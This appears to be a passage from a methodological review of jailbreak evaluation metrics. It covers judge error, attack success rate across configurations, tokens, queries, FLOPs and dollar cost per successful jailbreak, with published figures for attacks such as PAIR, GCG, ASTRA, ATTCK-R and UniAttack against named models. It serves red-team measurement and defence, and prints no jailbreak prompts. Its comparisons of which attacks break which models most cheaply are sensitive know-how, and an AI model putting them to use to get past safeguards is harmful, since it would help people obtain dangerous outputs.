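|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The first two columns follow from the accuracy and the reported rates. The number of tokens per success would look 30% higher for model A only because of how the judge scores its responses.

The developers of one attack noticed that their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for compliance, but rarely made this error on other models. Errors can also depend on the attack, because judges tend to flag responses as jailbroken when a confused model makes things up. This is a particular concern when an auxiliary task is too hard, because the model may fluently answer the wrong question. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge errors separately for each model and each method of attack. Timm and colleagues report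 them by model and domain, which doesn't show whether the judge does worse on encoded requests than on role-play.

### One configuration or many

Most attacks have settings, such as the choice of template or the number of rounds, and papers often report only the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two further numbers. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one tested configuration succeeds. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) describes how far the best configuration stands above the average:

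$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

Running PAIR on the open model Mistral 7B with three templates and one to three rounds gave nine configurations. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of 100 requests and the average was 39.7%, for a VSM of 0.425. With three rounds, at least one of the three templates succeeded on 88% of the requests, so a defender who blocked only the best template would have missed some that worked with the others.

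Maple and colleagues agree that every report should include the best configuration's success rate, which matters most if attackers will use that configuration. But they point out that this rate doesn't show which requests the other configurations reach. An attacker who already knows the best configuration needs about 1.4 attempts per success, while one who picks among the nine at random needs about 2.5. Finding the best configuration takes attempts too, and a best-case rate leaves those out.

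The average success rate and the VSM both depend on which configurations the researchers include. Maple and colleagues also tested an attack that teaches the model a letter code, using 36 combinations of settings. On Mistral 7B, the best combination had a success rate of 81%, the average was 15.9%, and the VSM was 0.80. Fifteen of the 36 combinations never succeeded. Excluding them would raise the average to 27.3% and lower the VSM to 0.66 without changing the attack.

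The best configuration, which produced the 81%, left all 26 letters unchanged, as the paper defines the setting. The request was therefore in plain text and any instructions about a code were only a pretext, so the 81% is also not evidence about encoding. No configuration that changed any letters succeeded on more than 28% of requests.

Union coverage rises with the number of tries as well as with the variety of the configurations, so, like any best-of-many figure, it should be compared with the best single configuration run equally often. It also accumulates the judge's false positives. If the false-positive rate is 2.3% and errors are independent, a request that the model refuses all 36 times has a 57% chance of being counted as a success at least once. The judge that Maple and colleagues used, HarmBench's classifier, seems to have had a much lower false-positive rate here. On two of their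 three models, it flagged none of the 4,800 responses from the 24 configurations, out of 36, that failed completely.

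## Tokens per successful jailbreak

Suppose someone tries an attack with 100 questions on the model that refuses everything about umbrellas. For each question, the attack can query the model up to eight times, and it stops when a judge accepts an answer. Each query uses 1,000 tokens. The attack succeeds on 25 questions after two queries each and fails on the other 75 after all eight, for a total of 650 queries and 650,000 tokens.

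Four different averages describe this test:

| Measure | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per query | 650,000 ÷ 650 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per successful attempt | 50,000 ÷ 25 | 2,000 |
| Tokens per attempt | 650,000 ÷ 100 | 6,500 |
| Tokens per success | 650,000 ÷ 25 | 26,000 |

Papers use all four, sometimes under similar names. Only the last includes everything the attacker spent to get the 25 answers.

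### Deriving the measure

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, derive the general formula while testing a defence against multi-turn attacks. Let $N$ be the number of attempts and $\bar{b}$ the average budget that an attempt uses, whether it succeeds or fails. Total spending is then $N\bar{b}$ and the number of successes is $N \cdot \text{ASR}$, so

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{N\bar{b}}{N \cdot \text{ASR}} = \frac{\bar{b}}{\text{ASR}}$$

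In the umbrella test, the number of tokens per successful jailbreak is 6,500 ÷ 0.25 = 26,000. The number of attempts cancels out, so tests with 100 and 500 requests estimate the same quantity, though the larger test is more precise. Miah and colleagues compare the measure to one from password security, the expected number of guesses before an attacker gets in.

These figures don't count tokens. They measure each attack in whatever unit its procedure uses, such as turns of conversation or rounds of search. Ten turns and ten rounds aren't comparable, so the figures can show how much more effort one attack takes against a defence, but not which of two attacks takes less effort. Counting tokens would allow that comparison because it gives different attacks a common unit.

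The result also depends on when an attack stops. In two of the attacks that Miah and colleagues ran, X-Teaming and Crescendo, every request gets three conversations, even if the first one succeeds. An attacker who wants a single answer would stop at the first success, so a test that always runs all three overstates the tokens that attacker needs. If each conversation has an independent 50% chance of success, running all three takes an average of 3.4 conversations per successful request, while stopping at the first success takes two.

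The number of attempts cancels only if every cost grows with it. Some attacks first spend a fixed number of tokens, $F$, on building a reusable prompt or a library of strategies. The formula then becomes

$$\text{tokens per success} = \frac{\bar{b}}{\text{ASR}} + \frac{F}{N \cdot \text{ASR}}$$

The second term is large for someone who wants one answer and shrinks as the same preparation serves more requests.

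If neither of two attacks spends tokens on setup, one that uses twice as many tokens per attempt as the other has to succeed more than twice as often to use fewer tokens per success. The "tokens per query" that Fang and colleagues plot against ASR are tokens per attempt, so dividing them by the ASR on the same plot gives tokens per success.

Their success rates show how much the rule's result can vary between models. On GPT-5.1, sampling attacks averaged 50.9% and victim-in-the-loop attacks 26.8%. A sampling attack with the average rate could therefore use up to 1.9 times as many tokens per attempt as a victim-in-the-loop attack without using more tokens per success. On GPT-4 the averages were 45.0% and 71.5%, so the victim-in-the-loop attack could use up to 1.6 times as many tokens per attempt.

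### Leaving out the failures

A common mistake is to measure the tokens used in successful attempts and divide by ASR. In the umbrella test this gives 2,000 ÷ 0.25 = 8,000, less than a third of the true figure. At an ASR of 25%, each success comes with three failures, and each failure used 8,000 tokens, so the correct sum is 2,000 + 3 × 8,000 = 26,000. In general,

$$\text{tokens per success} = \bar{s} + \frac{1 - \text{ASR}}{\text{ASR}} \cdot \bar{f}$$

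where $\bar{s}$ is the average for successful attempts and $\bar{f}$ the average for failed ones.

The shortcut is correct only if failures and successes cost the same. An attack that stops when it succeeds usually uses the most tokens on requests that fail. In the sampling attack that Fang and colleagues traced, two requests succeeded on the first query and the third failed after 20. That is 22 queries for two successes, or 11 per success, whereas the shortcut gives 1.5.

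Leaving failed requests out of the average is a mistake that can hide large differences between attacks. *ASTRA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared seven attacks on 400 HarmBench requests and eight models, with a limit of ten queries per request. It averaged queries over successful requests only, and describes this as a fair comparison of efficiency. By that measure, CipherChat, which uses ciphers, and ReNeLLM, which rewords requests and embeds them in scenarios, look equally efficient, at 2.7 queries each.

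CipherChat succeeded on 32.1% of requests and ReNeLLM on 59.7%. If every failure used all ten queries, CipherChat needed about 24 queries per success and ReNeLLM about nine. CipherChat's average of 2.7 queries also leaves out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it never succeeded on that model.

### When a more expensive attack costs less per success

ASTRA, the attack that Liu and colleagues propose, uses helper models to write prompts, score the responses and keep a library of what has worked. All of this adds tokens to each query. They compared its cost with that of PAIR, the simpler prompt-rewriting attack, and used the same tokenizer for both. The last row below is a recalculation that includes the failed attempts:

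| | ASTRA | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per query | 10,710 | 1,936 |
| Queries per successful attempt | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Tokens per successful attempt | 25,704 | 10,648 |
| Average ASR | 80.6% | 30.7% |
| Tokens per success, as reported | 31,890 | 34,684 |
| Tokens per success, if failures use ten queries | about 51,500 | about 54,300 |

A successful ASTRA attempt uses more than twice as many tokens as a successful PAIR attempt. But PAIR fails on more than two requests for each one that succeeds, so after dividing by attack success rate (ASR), ASTRA uses about 8% fewer tokens per jailbreak. Comparing the attacks by tokens per query or per successful attempt would wrongly rank PAIR as more efficient.

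The reported figures for tokens per success contain the mistake just described. Liu and colleagues divide the tokens for successful attempts by ASR, which assumes each failure stopped after 2.4 queries for ASTRA or 5.5 for PAIR. Both attacks had a limit of ten queries. An ASTRA failure that reaches this limit uses 107,100 tokens, about four times as many as a success.

Correcting this raises both figures by more than half but leaves ASTRA about 5% ahead. The two errors nearly cancel in the comparison because ASTRA fails less often, but each of its failures uses far more tokens than the shortcut assumes.

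A 5% gap is too small to conclude much from, partly because the correction is approximate. It multiplies average tokens per query by the number of queries, which assumes that later queries use about as many tokens as earlier ones. But ASTRA passes the record of its previous tries to the model that writes the next prompt, so later queries may be longer, and failed attempts include the most later queries.

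Averaging over eight models also hides most of the variation. The following estimates use the success rate and query count for each model, and assume the same tokens per query on all of them:

| Model | ASTRA: ASR | ASTRA: tokens per success | PAIR: ASR | PAIR: tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.5% | 17,700 | 53.3% | 24,500 |
| GPT-4o | 93.8% | 25,300 | 38.8% | 41,800 |
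| Llama 3 8B | 54.5% | 125,800 | 17.8% | 99,700 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.0% | 237,500 | 4.0% | 479,000 |

ASTRA uses half as many tokens per successful jailbreak as PAIR on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but about a quarter more on Llama 3 8B, the only one of the eight models on which PAIR uses fewer. ASTRA's token use also rises more than thirteenfold from the easiest model to the hardest, so 51,500 tokens is a poor estimate for either.

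Liu and colleagues also tested three newer models. On GPT-5.1, ASTRA succeeded 92.0% of the time and PAIR 12.5%. Even by the shortcut, PAIR used about three times as many tokens per success on that model, roughly 84,000 against 27,000. Failures are harder to include for these models because the query limit is unclear. PAIR's successes averaged 10.4 queries on Gemini 3 Flash and 10.8 on Qwen3-Max, which is impossible with a limit of ten.

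### When a higher success rate doesn't pay for itself

Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *ATTCK-R*, report the opposite outcome for their own attack. ATTCK-R holds a conversation with the target, plans several turns ahead, and after a failure can resume from an earlier point. They compared it with three other multi-turn attacks on models that had a long safety prompt, a set of standing instructions listing what to refuse:

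| Attack | Tokens per conversation | ASR | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 31,200 | 67.2% | 46,400 |
| GALA | 32,000 | 60.8% | 52,600 |
| RED QUEEN | 29,500 | 54.2% | 54,400 |
| ATTCK-R | 53,200 | 70.6% | 75,400 |

ATTCK-R has the highest success rate and uses the most tokens per success. It uses 66% more tokens per conversation than GALA, the attack it builds on, but succeeds only 16% more often. Because each conversation takes 53,200 tokens, ATTCK-R would use more tokens per success than GALA even if it succeeded every time.

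Over 100 conversations, ATTCK-R would use 2.12 million more tokens than GALA and produce about ten more successes, or roughly 216,000 extra tokens per additional success. Compared with X-Teaming, each additional success takes about 647,000 extra tokens. A tester who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible may still accept the extra token use, but an attacker who just wants answers to many requests would do better with X-Teaming.

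Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their attack, ATTCK-R, uses the most tokens per success. They argue that it is effective and fast, producing 0.494 successes per hour against 0.461 for GALA. On GPT-5.5, the newest model they tested, it was only slightly more effective than GALA, succeeding on 60% of HarmBench requests against 58%.

The gap between ATTCK-R and GALA is too large for judge error to explain. Rahman and colleagues estimate that errors by their judge could shift each ASR by about 2.5 percentage points, which would put ATTCK-R between 72,800 and 78,100 tokens per success and GALA between 50,600 and 54,900. The order of GALA and RED QUEEN is less certain. RED QUEEN's published rates on the eight open models and JailbreakBench also average 51.4%, and using that rate instead of 54.2% would raise its figure to about 57,400 tokens per success.

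A mismatch of units could affect all four figures. The success rates are per request, and a request can get up to three retries within the budget, but the token counts are per conversation. If a retry counts as a new conversation, the division leaves out some of the tokens used in failed attempts. For example, if successful requests took one conversation and failed ones took three, ATTCK-R would use about 120,000 tokens per success and GALA about 94,000. ATTCK-R would still use the most tokens of the four, but by a smaller margin.

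### Which tokens belong in the total

An attack uses tokens on the target model's input, output and reasoning. It can also use them on other models that write prompts or plan the conversation, and on a judge that reads each response.

Rahman and colleagues break down the 53,200 tokens that ATTCK-R uses per conversation:

| Activity | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the first message | 2,510 | 5% |
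| Planning later messages | 18,700 | 35% |
| Updating notes on the conversation | 15,750 | 30% |
| Judging responses | 4,380 | 8% |
| Recovering from failed tries | 7,210 | 14% |
| Recording tactics for later use | 4,650 | 9% |

These items add up to the full 53,200 tokens, and none of them is for the target model. Unless the target's tokens are included under another heading, the total omits all of the target's input and output. The omission may not change the ranking for an attack with this much planning, but an attack without helper models uses only the target's tokens.

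The total should include the judge's tokens when the attack uses the judge's scores to decide what to do next, as in ATTCK-R and ASTRA, because an attacker would have to pay for them. If the judge only scores finished responses for a paper, its tokens are a research expense. An attacker would still have to find out which responses are real answers, but could do this by reading them.

Conversations also use more tokens than their text contains, because the model usually rereads everything so far with each new message. Suppose a conversation has eight turns, each with a 100-token message and a 400-token reply. The text is 4,000 tokens long, but the model reads 14,800 tokens and writes 3,200, for a total of 18,000. If a planner and a judge also reread the conversation at each turn, the total rises further. Tokens per query therefore tend to grow as a conversation gets longer, and failed conversations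 use especially many tokens.

A combined token count gives a token from a small helper model the same weight as one from an expensive flagship model. When Liu and colleagues replaced ASTRA's helper models with the small open model Qwen3-8B, its attack success rate on GPT-4o fell from 93.8% to 70.8%. This drop would probably raise tokens per success, even if each token became much cheaper.

Researchers can avoid differences between tokenizers by saving the text of every exchange and counting it all with one tokenizer, but they can't do this for reasoning that a provider hides. Reports are therefore most useful when they give separate token counts for the target's input, output and reasoning, the helper models, and the judge, so that readers can exclude or convert any of them.

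### Counting only the prompt

Some token counts for single-pass attacks include only the prompt. This is convenient because the length of a finished prompt doesn't depend on the target's response. Output length varies with the model, its settings and whether it refuses, and researchers may be unable to see the model's reasoning.

The prompt can be a small part of the cost. Suppose a call has 400 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, at illustrative prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The input costs $0.0016 and the output costs $0.02, so counting only the prompt leaves out 71% of the tokens and 93% of the cost.

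When output tokens are counted, failures can also use fewer tokens than successes, because a refusal is usually short. If refusals in this example have 50 output tokens and the ASR is 25%, each success takes an average of 1,400 + 3 × 450 = 2,750 tokens. Dividing the tokens used in a successful call by the ASR would give 5,600, about twice the true figure, although the same mistake led to an underestimate for multi-query attacks.

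Counting only prompt tokens can reverse the ranking of auxiliary-task attacks by token use. A short encoded prompt may make a reasoning model use thousands of hidden reasoning tokens to recover the request, while a longer prompt with an easy clue may need few. An easy task can therefore reduce tokens per success in two ways, because the model solves it more often and may need less reasoning to do so.

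### The lowest published figures

The importance of what a count includes is clearest in the results for UniAttack, a single-pass attack that puts requests into a template built beforehand. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, tested it with the 520 AdvBench requests and report between 253 and 1,405 tokens per success. Those figures are far below the ones for ASTRA or ATTCK-R. The last column here is tokens per success multiplied by ASR, which recovers the average per attempt:

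| Model | ASR | Tokens per success | Queries per success | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 98.65% | 253.4 | 1.01 | 250 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 87.30% | 286.3 | 1.14 | 250 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.00% | 353.3 | 1.01 | 350 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.92% | 361.1 | 1.03 | 350 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 85.18% | 586.9 | 1.17 | 500 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.57% | 1,405.4 | 2.81 | 500 |

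The number of tokens per attempt is the same for both models from each provider, including 390 for the two OpenAI models tested. This would be very unlikely if the count included responses, because DeepSeek's Reasoner writes out its reasoning while its Chat model does not, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused far more often than Claude 3 Haiku. When Wang and colleagues removed parts of their method, which changed the prompts, tokens per query stayed close to the same values.

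The most likely explanation is that they counted or assumed a fixed prompt length for each provider. They define the measure only as the ratio of "consumed LLM tokens" to successful attacks. If this explanation is right, differences in tokens per success between two models from one provider reflect only their success rates. Differences between providers may come from different tokenizers, different templates, or both.

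Building the template also uses tokens. The method runs trials of several existing attacks, has a helper model rewrite candidate templates, and tests the results over several rounds. If this took a hypothetical two million tokens and the template were used only for the 520 requests sent to DeepSeek V3.2 Chat, it would add about 3,900 tokens to each success, about 15 times the reported figure. Spread over a million successes, the same work would add two tokens to each. The reported figures are therefore best read as the number of prompt tokens needed per success when reusing a finished template.

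Wang and colleagues report that UniAttack needs 0.03% to 4.96% as many tokens per success as the attacks they compared it with. They describe running PAIR and another iterative attack for 20 rounds of refinement, then making a final query with the resulting prompt. If these attacks ran all 20 rounds even after finding a prompt that worked, the test overstates how many tokens they need. And if the count for PAIR includes tokens used by the model that rewrites its prompts, but the count for UniAttack leaves out tokens used by the model that wrote its templates, the two totals measure different things.

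One of their results suggests that refusals explain only part of PAIR's token use per success. Against a version of Llama 3 8B with its safety training removed, PAIR succeeded on 29% of requests, compared with 98% for UniAttack. The model had little reason to refuse, so most of these failures probably came from something else, such as rewriting that changed the request or a judge that missed some successful answers.

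### Uncertainty and zero successes

Tokens per success depends on ASR, so a small test can leave it very uncertain. Suppose an attack uses 500 tokens per attempt and succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts. The estimate is 500 ÷ 0.30, or about 1,667 tokens per success. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for the ASR is about 21.9% to 39.6%, which gives a range of roughly 1,260 to 2,280 tokens per success.

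The range extends further above the estimate than below it because dividing by a small ASR magnifies small differences in it. A drop of one percentage point raises the number of tokens per success by about 3% when the true ASR is 30%, but doubles it when the true ASR is 2%. Estimates for well-defended models are therefore the least certain, even before allowing for judge error.

The range is wider when failures use more tokens than successes. In the umbrella test, 25 successes in 100 attempts give an interval for the ASR of about 17.5% to 34.3%. With 2,000 tokens per success and 8,000 per failure, tokens per success could range from about 17,300 to 39,600. This range assumes that the average token counts for successes and failures are known exactly. If token use varies a lot between attempts, a better method is to draw many new samples from the recorded attempts, with repetition allowed,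 and recalculate tokens per success for each sample.

Repeated attempts on the same request provide less information than attempts on different requests. In a test of 100 attempts, ten on each of ten requests, two unusually easy requests could account for most of the successes. Samples from such a test should consist of whole requests, with all their attempts, so that the range reflects how much the requests differ.

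The same methods can show which differences between attacks are larger than chance would explain. PAIR's 4.0% success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is only 16 successes out of 400. Under the assumptions used for the estimates by model, PAIR could need about 300,000 to 780,000 tokens per success on that model, compared with about 200,000 to 280,000 for ASTRA. The ranges don't overlap, so ASTRA probably uses fewer tokens per success there, although the size of the difference is uncertain.

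If no attempt succeeds, the formula divides by zero, but the test can still give a lower bound on tokens per success. When the true success rate is $p$, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^{100}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 3%. A rate above 3% is therefore hard to reconcile with 100 failures. At 500 tokens per attempt, a rate of at most 3% means at least about 16,700 tokens per success.

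Dividing the total tokens used by three gives the same result quickly, here 50,000 ÷ 3. A developer who wants evidence that an attack takes at least a million tokens per success would therefore have to use about three million tokens on it without a success. The bound applies only to the attack tested and to similar requests, since a different attack might succeed on the first try.

CipherChat failed on all 400 requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to ten queries each. If it used all 4,000 queries, the same calculation gives a lower bound of about 1,300 queries per success.

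## Queries, computation and dollars as measures of cost

Queries, computation and dollars each measure something that token counts leave out. Forty short queries that a model refuses can use 6,000 tokens, and so can one query that triggers long reasoning, but the forty queries give the provider forty chances to notice the account. Computation includes the work that an attacker does on their own hardware. Dollars account for differences in price between models, since the same number of tokens costs far more on a flagship model than on a small one.

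### Queries and the risk of detection

To account for the risk of detection, Menon and Cheng keep the yes-or-no judgment of success but give less credit for late successes. The score for request $i$ is

$$Z_i = \max\left\{0,\ S_i - c\left(\frac{K_i}{N}\right)^2\right\}$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, $K_i$ is the number of queries after the first, and $N$ is the limit on $K_i$. The constant $c$ sets the size of the penalty, and Menon and Cheng use 0.2. A success on the first query then scores 1, one halfway to the limit scores 0.95, and one at the limit scores 0.8. The step-discounted success rate is the average of these scores over all requests.

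They applied it to GCG with 250 steps, PAIR with 20, and PAP, which rewrites the request once as a persuasive message. PAP makes only one query, so its score equals its ASR.

| Model | GCG: ASR | GCG: discounted | PAIR: ASR | PAIR: discounted | PAP: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54.0% | 45.3% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% | 39.0% | 31.0% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 53.0% | 45.1% | 60.0% | 48.0% | 60.8% |

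PAIR's discounted score is exactly 0.8 times its ASR on all three models, which is the largest discount the formula allows. This can happen only if every success counted as using the full budget, which is consistent with Menon and Cheng's statement that PAIR ran all 20 iterations. The discounted score therefore doesn't show how early the successes came, and it adds nothing to PAIR's ASR. Menon and Cheng suggest that PAIR loses more than GCG because each of its iterations costs more, but the formula has no term for the cost of an iteration.

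The choice of $c$ can also change a ranking. On Mistral 7B, PAIR leads PAP by six points on ASR but trails it by 0.2 points after the discount. With $c$ at 0.19 instead of 0.2, PAIR would still be ahead.

The formula is a weak measure of exposure for two reasons. A failed request scores zero whether it took one query or 20, although the provider could have noticed any of them. The penalty also depends on the share of the budget used, not on the number of queries. A success that uses all 20 of 20 permitted queries scores 0.80, while one that makes 200 further queries out of a possible 250 scores 0.87. GCG's count usually doesn't measure exposure at all, because the attack needs the model's internal gradients and so runs on a downloaded copy that no provider monitors.

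A more direct approach is to estimate the chance of detection. If each query has an independent 1% chance of getting the account closed, the chance of losing the account is 18% after 20 queries and 92% after 250. For repeated attacks, multiplying the queries per success (failed attempts included) by 1% gives the approximate number of accounts lost per successful answer. An attack that needs 24 queries per success would lose about one account for every four answers.

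The chance of detection per query varies a great deal between services. When Timm and colleagues sent their harmful requests without any jailbreak, the API for Claude Fable 5 rejected every one before the model generated anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro's API rejected almost all the biology requests but none of the cyber requests. A rejected query at least gives the provider a record to act on, so ten queries to one service may carry more risk than a hundred to another. Testers face this risk too, because probing for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies (Gleave et al., *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

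### Computation away from the target

An attacker can do most of the work on a downloaded model and send the target only the finished prompt, so the provider sees few queries and bills few tokens. To include the work done on the downloaded model, *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. The paper borrows the idea from cryptography, where a system's "work factor" is the computation needed to break it.

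For a model with $N$ parameters that processes $L$ tokens, the standard approximation is

$$C \approx 2NL$$

Computing gradients adds about twice the computation of a forward pass. The table shows the computation for one step of an attack on a model with seven billion parameters, using lengths within the ranges that Ehghaghi and colleagues report. One TFLOP is a trillion floating-point operations.

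| Part of the step | TFLOPs |
|---|---|
| The target writes a reply of 250 tokens | 3.5 |
| A judge with eight billion parameters reads 2,000 tokens | 32 |
| GCG computes gradients and tries 128 variants of a 100-token prompt | 183 |

A simple template attack needs only the first two parts. PAIR also runs the helper model to rewrite the prompt, and GCG adds the search in the last row. A GCG step therefore takes about six times as much computation as a template step, or more than 50 times as much if the judge is excluded, a difference that a count of steps doesn't show.

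From many runs, Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of requests broken against the average computation spent. They summarise each curve by the computation at which an attack first succeeds on half the requests. The table gives that figure in TFLOPs for 200 HarmBench requests, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets:

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
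| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

The templates come from Wei and colleagues' 2023 paper and include role-play, instructions that discourage refusal, and Base64. On the 7B model, they succeed more often than GCG and use about a seventeenth of the computation.

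Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are much better protected against GCG but only slightly better against templates. However, most of the twentyfold rise in GCG's computation from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest comes from model size. The largest has 14 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes 14 times as much computation by definition, which leaves a factor of only about 1.4 for greater resistance. The fall in the success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model is harder to break with GCG.

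SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training by reinforcement learning. It took somewhat more computation to break than the original model with PAIR or templates, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the extra training used attacks in natural language, which look nothing like GCG's strings of odd characters. With templates, harassment requests took about five times as much computation as cybercrime requests.

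Two attacks marked "not reached" can still differ in efficiency. GCG and PAIR both stayed below 50% success on one version of Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, so both receive that entry. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore also report *average efficiency*, the area under the curve divided by the total computation. PAIR's average efficiency was seven times that of GCG.

The table's absolute figures are less certain than they appear. The cost formulas include a pass through the judge at every step, which would take at least 29 TFLOPs at the lengths given. Several entries are lower than that, so the researchers must have counted the judge differently from how their formulas do. GCG also ran for only ten steps, so "not reached" means not reached within ten steps. It ran for 250 steps in Menon and Cheng's test and 500 in the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined.

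The experiment closest to an attack on a hosted model ran GCG's search on a small surrogate, Qwen2.5 0.5B, and sent the resulting prompts to Qwen3 8B. Each search step took about a sixteenth of the computation it would have on the target. The prompts succeeded on 15% of requests, and the rate levelled off early, so a longer search on the same surrogate would probably not have helped much.

Computation on this scale is cheap. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed three to ten hours on one graphics processor to run GCG on 200 requests, depending on the model. If the 7B model took the full ten hours, each success took about four minutes of processor time, given its 73% success rate, or seven cents at an illustrative $1 per hour. Outsiders usually can't calculate the computation per success for a hosted model, because providers rarely publish parameter counts. The attacker pays the provider's price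 regardless of how much computation the model uses.

### How FAR.AI puts a price on a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of a universal jailbreak, which is more valuable than one harmful answer. Their announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls such a jailbreak a "reusable key".

A program made 1,000 candidate attacks by randomly combining techniques from a list of 67 known ones, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from the same list. Each candidate went through up to three rounds in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The first round used eight requests per domain. Candidates that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half faced the full set of 72. A candidate had to succeed on at least 75% of the full set to count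 as a universal jailbreak.

These are the results from July 2026:

| Model | Found by random search | Found by the expert | Average cost, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |

The $58 and $278 figures are total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply total spending of about $3,650 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first round alone took 40,000 requests per model, so each request cost at most about nine cents on Grok and 13 cents on Gemini.

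The announcement says the $58 attack worked across every domain tested, which is more than the report claims. A candidate counted if it was universal in at least one of the five domains, and the tests found no universal candidate for Grok 4.5 in biology.

**From an average to a single attacker.** Timm and colleagues point out that a real attacker may need only one universal jailbreak, and that an average treats near-copies of one idea as separate discoveries. They therefore also model an attacker who works through the candidates in random order and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is a product of four factors:

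$$\text{cost} = \bar{c} \times \big[8 + 95\,\bar{s}\,\big] \times \frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v} \times R$$

The first factor, $\bar{c}$, is the average price of trying one candidate on one request, calculated from the tokens used and the provider's prices.

The bracket is the average number of tries per candidate. The attacker screens each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. A share $\bar{s}$ of the candidates passes this screen, and each of these needs another 95 tries to complete a confirmation test of 103. A candidate passes that test if it succeeds at least 78 times, which is 75% of 103, rounded up.

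The sample size of 103 comes from a standard calculation. It is the smallest that can give a candidate with a true success rate of 75% at most a 5% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 85% at least an 80% chance. But the pass mark of 78 is too low to meet the first condition, because a candidate with a true rate of exactly 75% would reach it nearly half the time.

Timm and colleagues also adjust each success rate before modelling the confirmation. They count rates of 50% or less as zero and rates of 90% or more as certain success, with a sliding scale in between. With that adjustment, the chances of passing are approximately:

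| Candidate's success rate | Passes the screen of 8 | Passes the confirmation of 103 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 30% | 19% | 0% |
| 50% | 64% | 0% |
| 70% | 94% | 1% |
| 75% | 97% | 37% |
| 80% | 99% | 97% |

The screen saves money because most random candidates are poor. It takes eight tries instead of 103 to discard nearly all candidates that work 10% of the time, and it rarely discards a good one.

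The third factor is the number of candidates the attacker works through. $|V|$ is the size of the pool, and $w_v$ is the probability that candidate $v$ passes both tests. If the probabilities for a pool of 1,000 candidates add up to 20, the attacker expects to work through 50 candidates.

$R$ corrects for near-duplicates. Timm and colleagues measure the similarity of two candidates as the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, excluding techniques common to the whole pool. For ten equally good candidates, $R$ ranges from 1 if they have nothing in common to 10 if they are identical. It is 6.4 if every pair shares three techniques out of five.

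With illustrative values of five cents per try, 15 tries per candidate, 50 candidates and an $R$ of 2, the estimate is $75.

The correction for near-duplicates, $R$, is the hardest factor to justify as a cost. If ten of 1,000 candidates work, an attacker who tries them in random order reaches the first after about 91 candidates on average, whether the ten are near-copies or completely different. Similarity matters more to the defender, who could block ten near-copies with one fix. $R$ therefore makes the dollar figure partly a measure of how many separate weaknesses a model has, and raises it above what this attacker would expect to pay.

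### The assumed attacker changes the price

Timm and colleagues ran the same calculation for an attacker who skips the screen and puts every candidate through the full test:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, screened | Grok 4.5, unscreened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, unscreened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
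| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

For Grok 4.5 in chemistry, skipping the screen raises the cost estimate sevenfold with the same model, candidates and prices. If the other factors stay roughly the same, the screening attacker uses about 15 tries per candidate, which means about 7% of candidates pass the screen. Across the table, the increase ranges from less than fivefold to nearly elevenfold.

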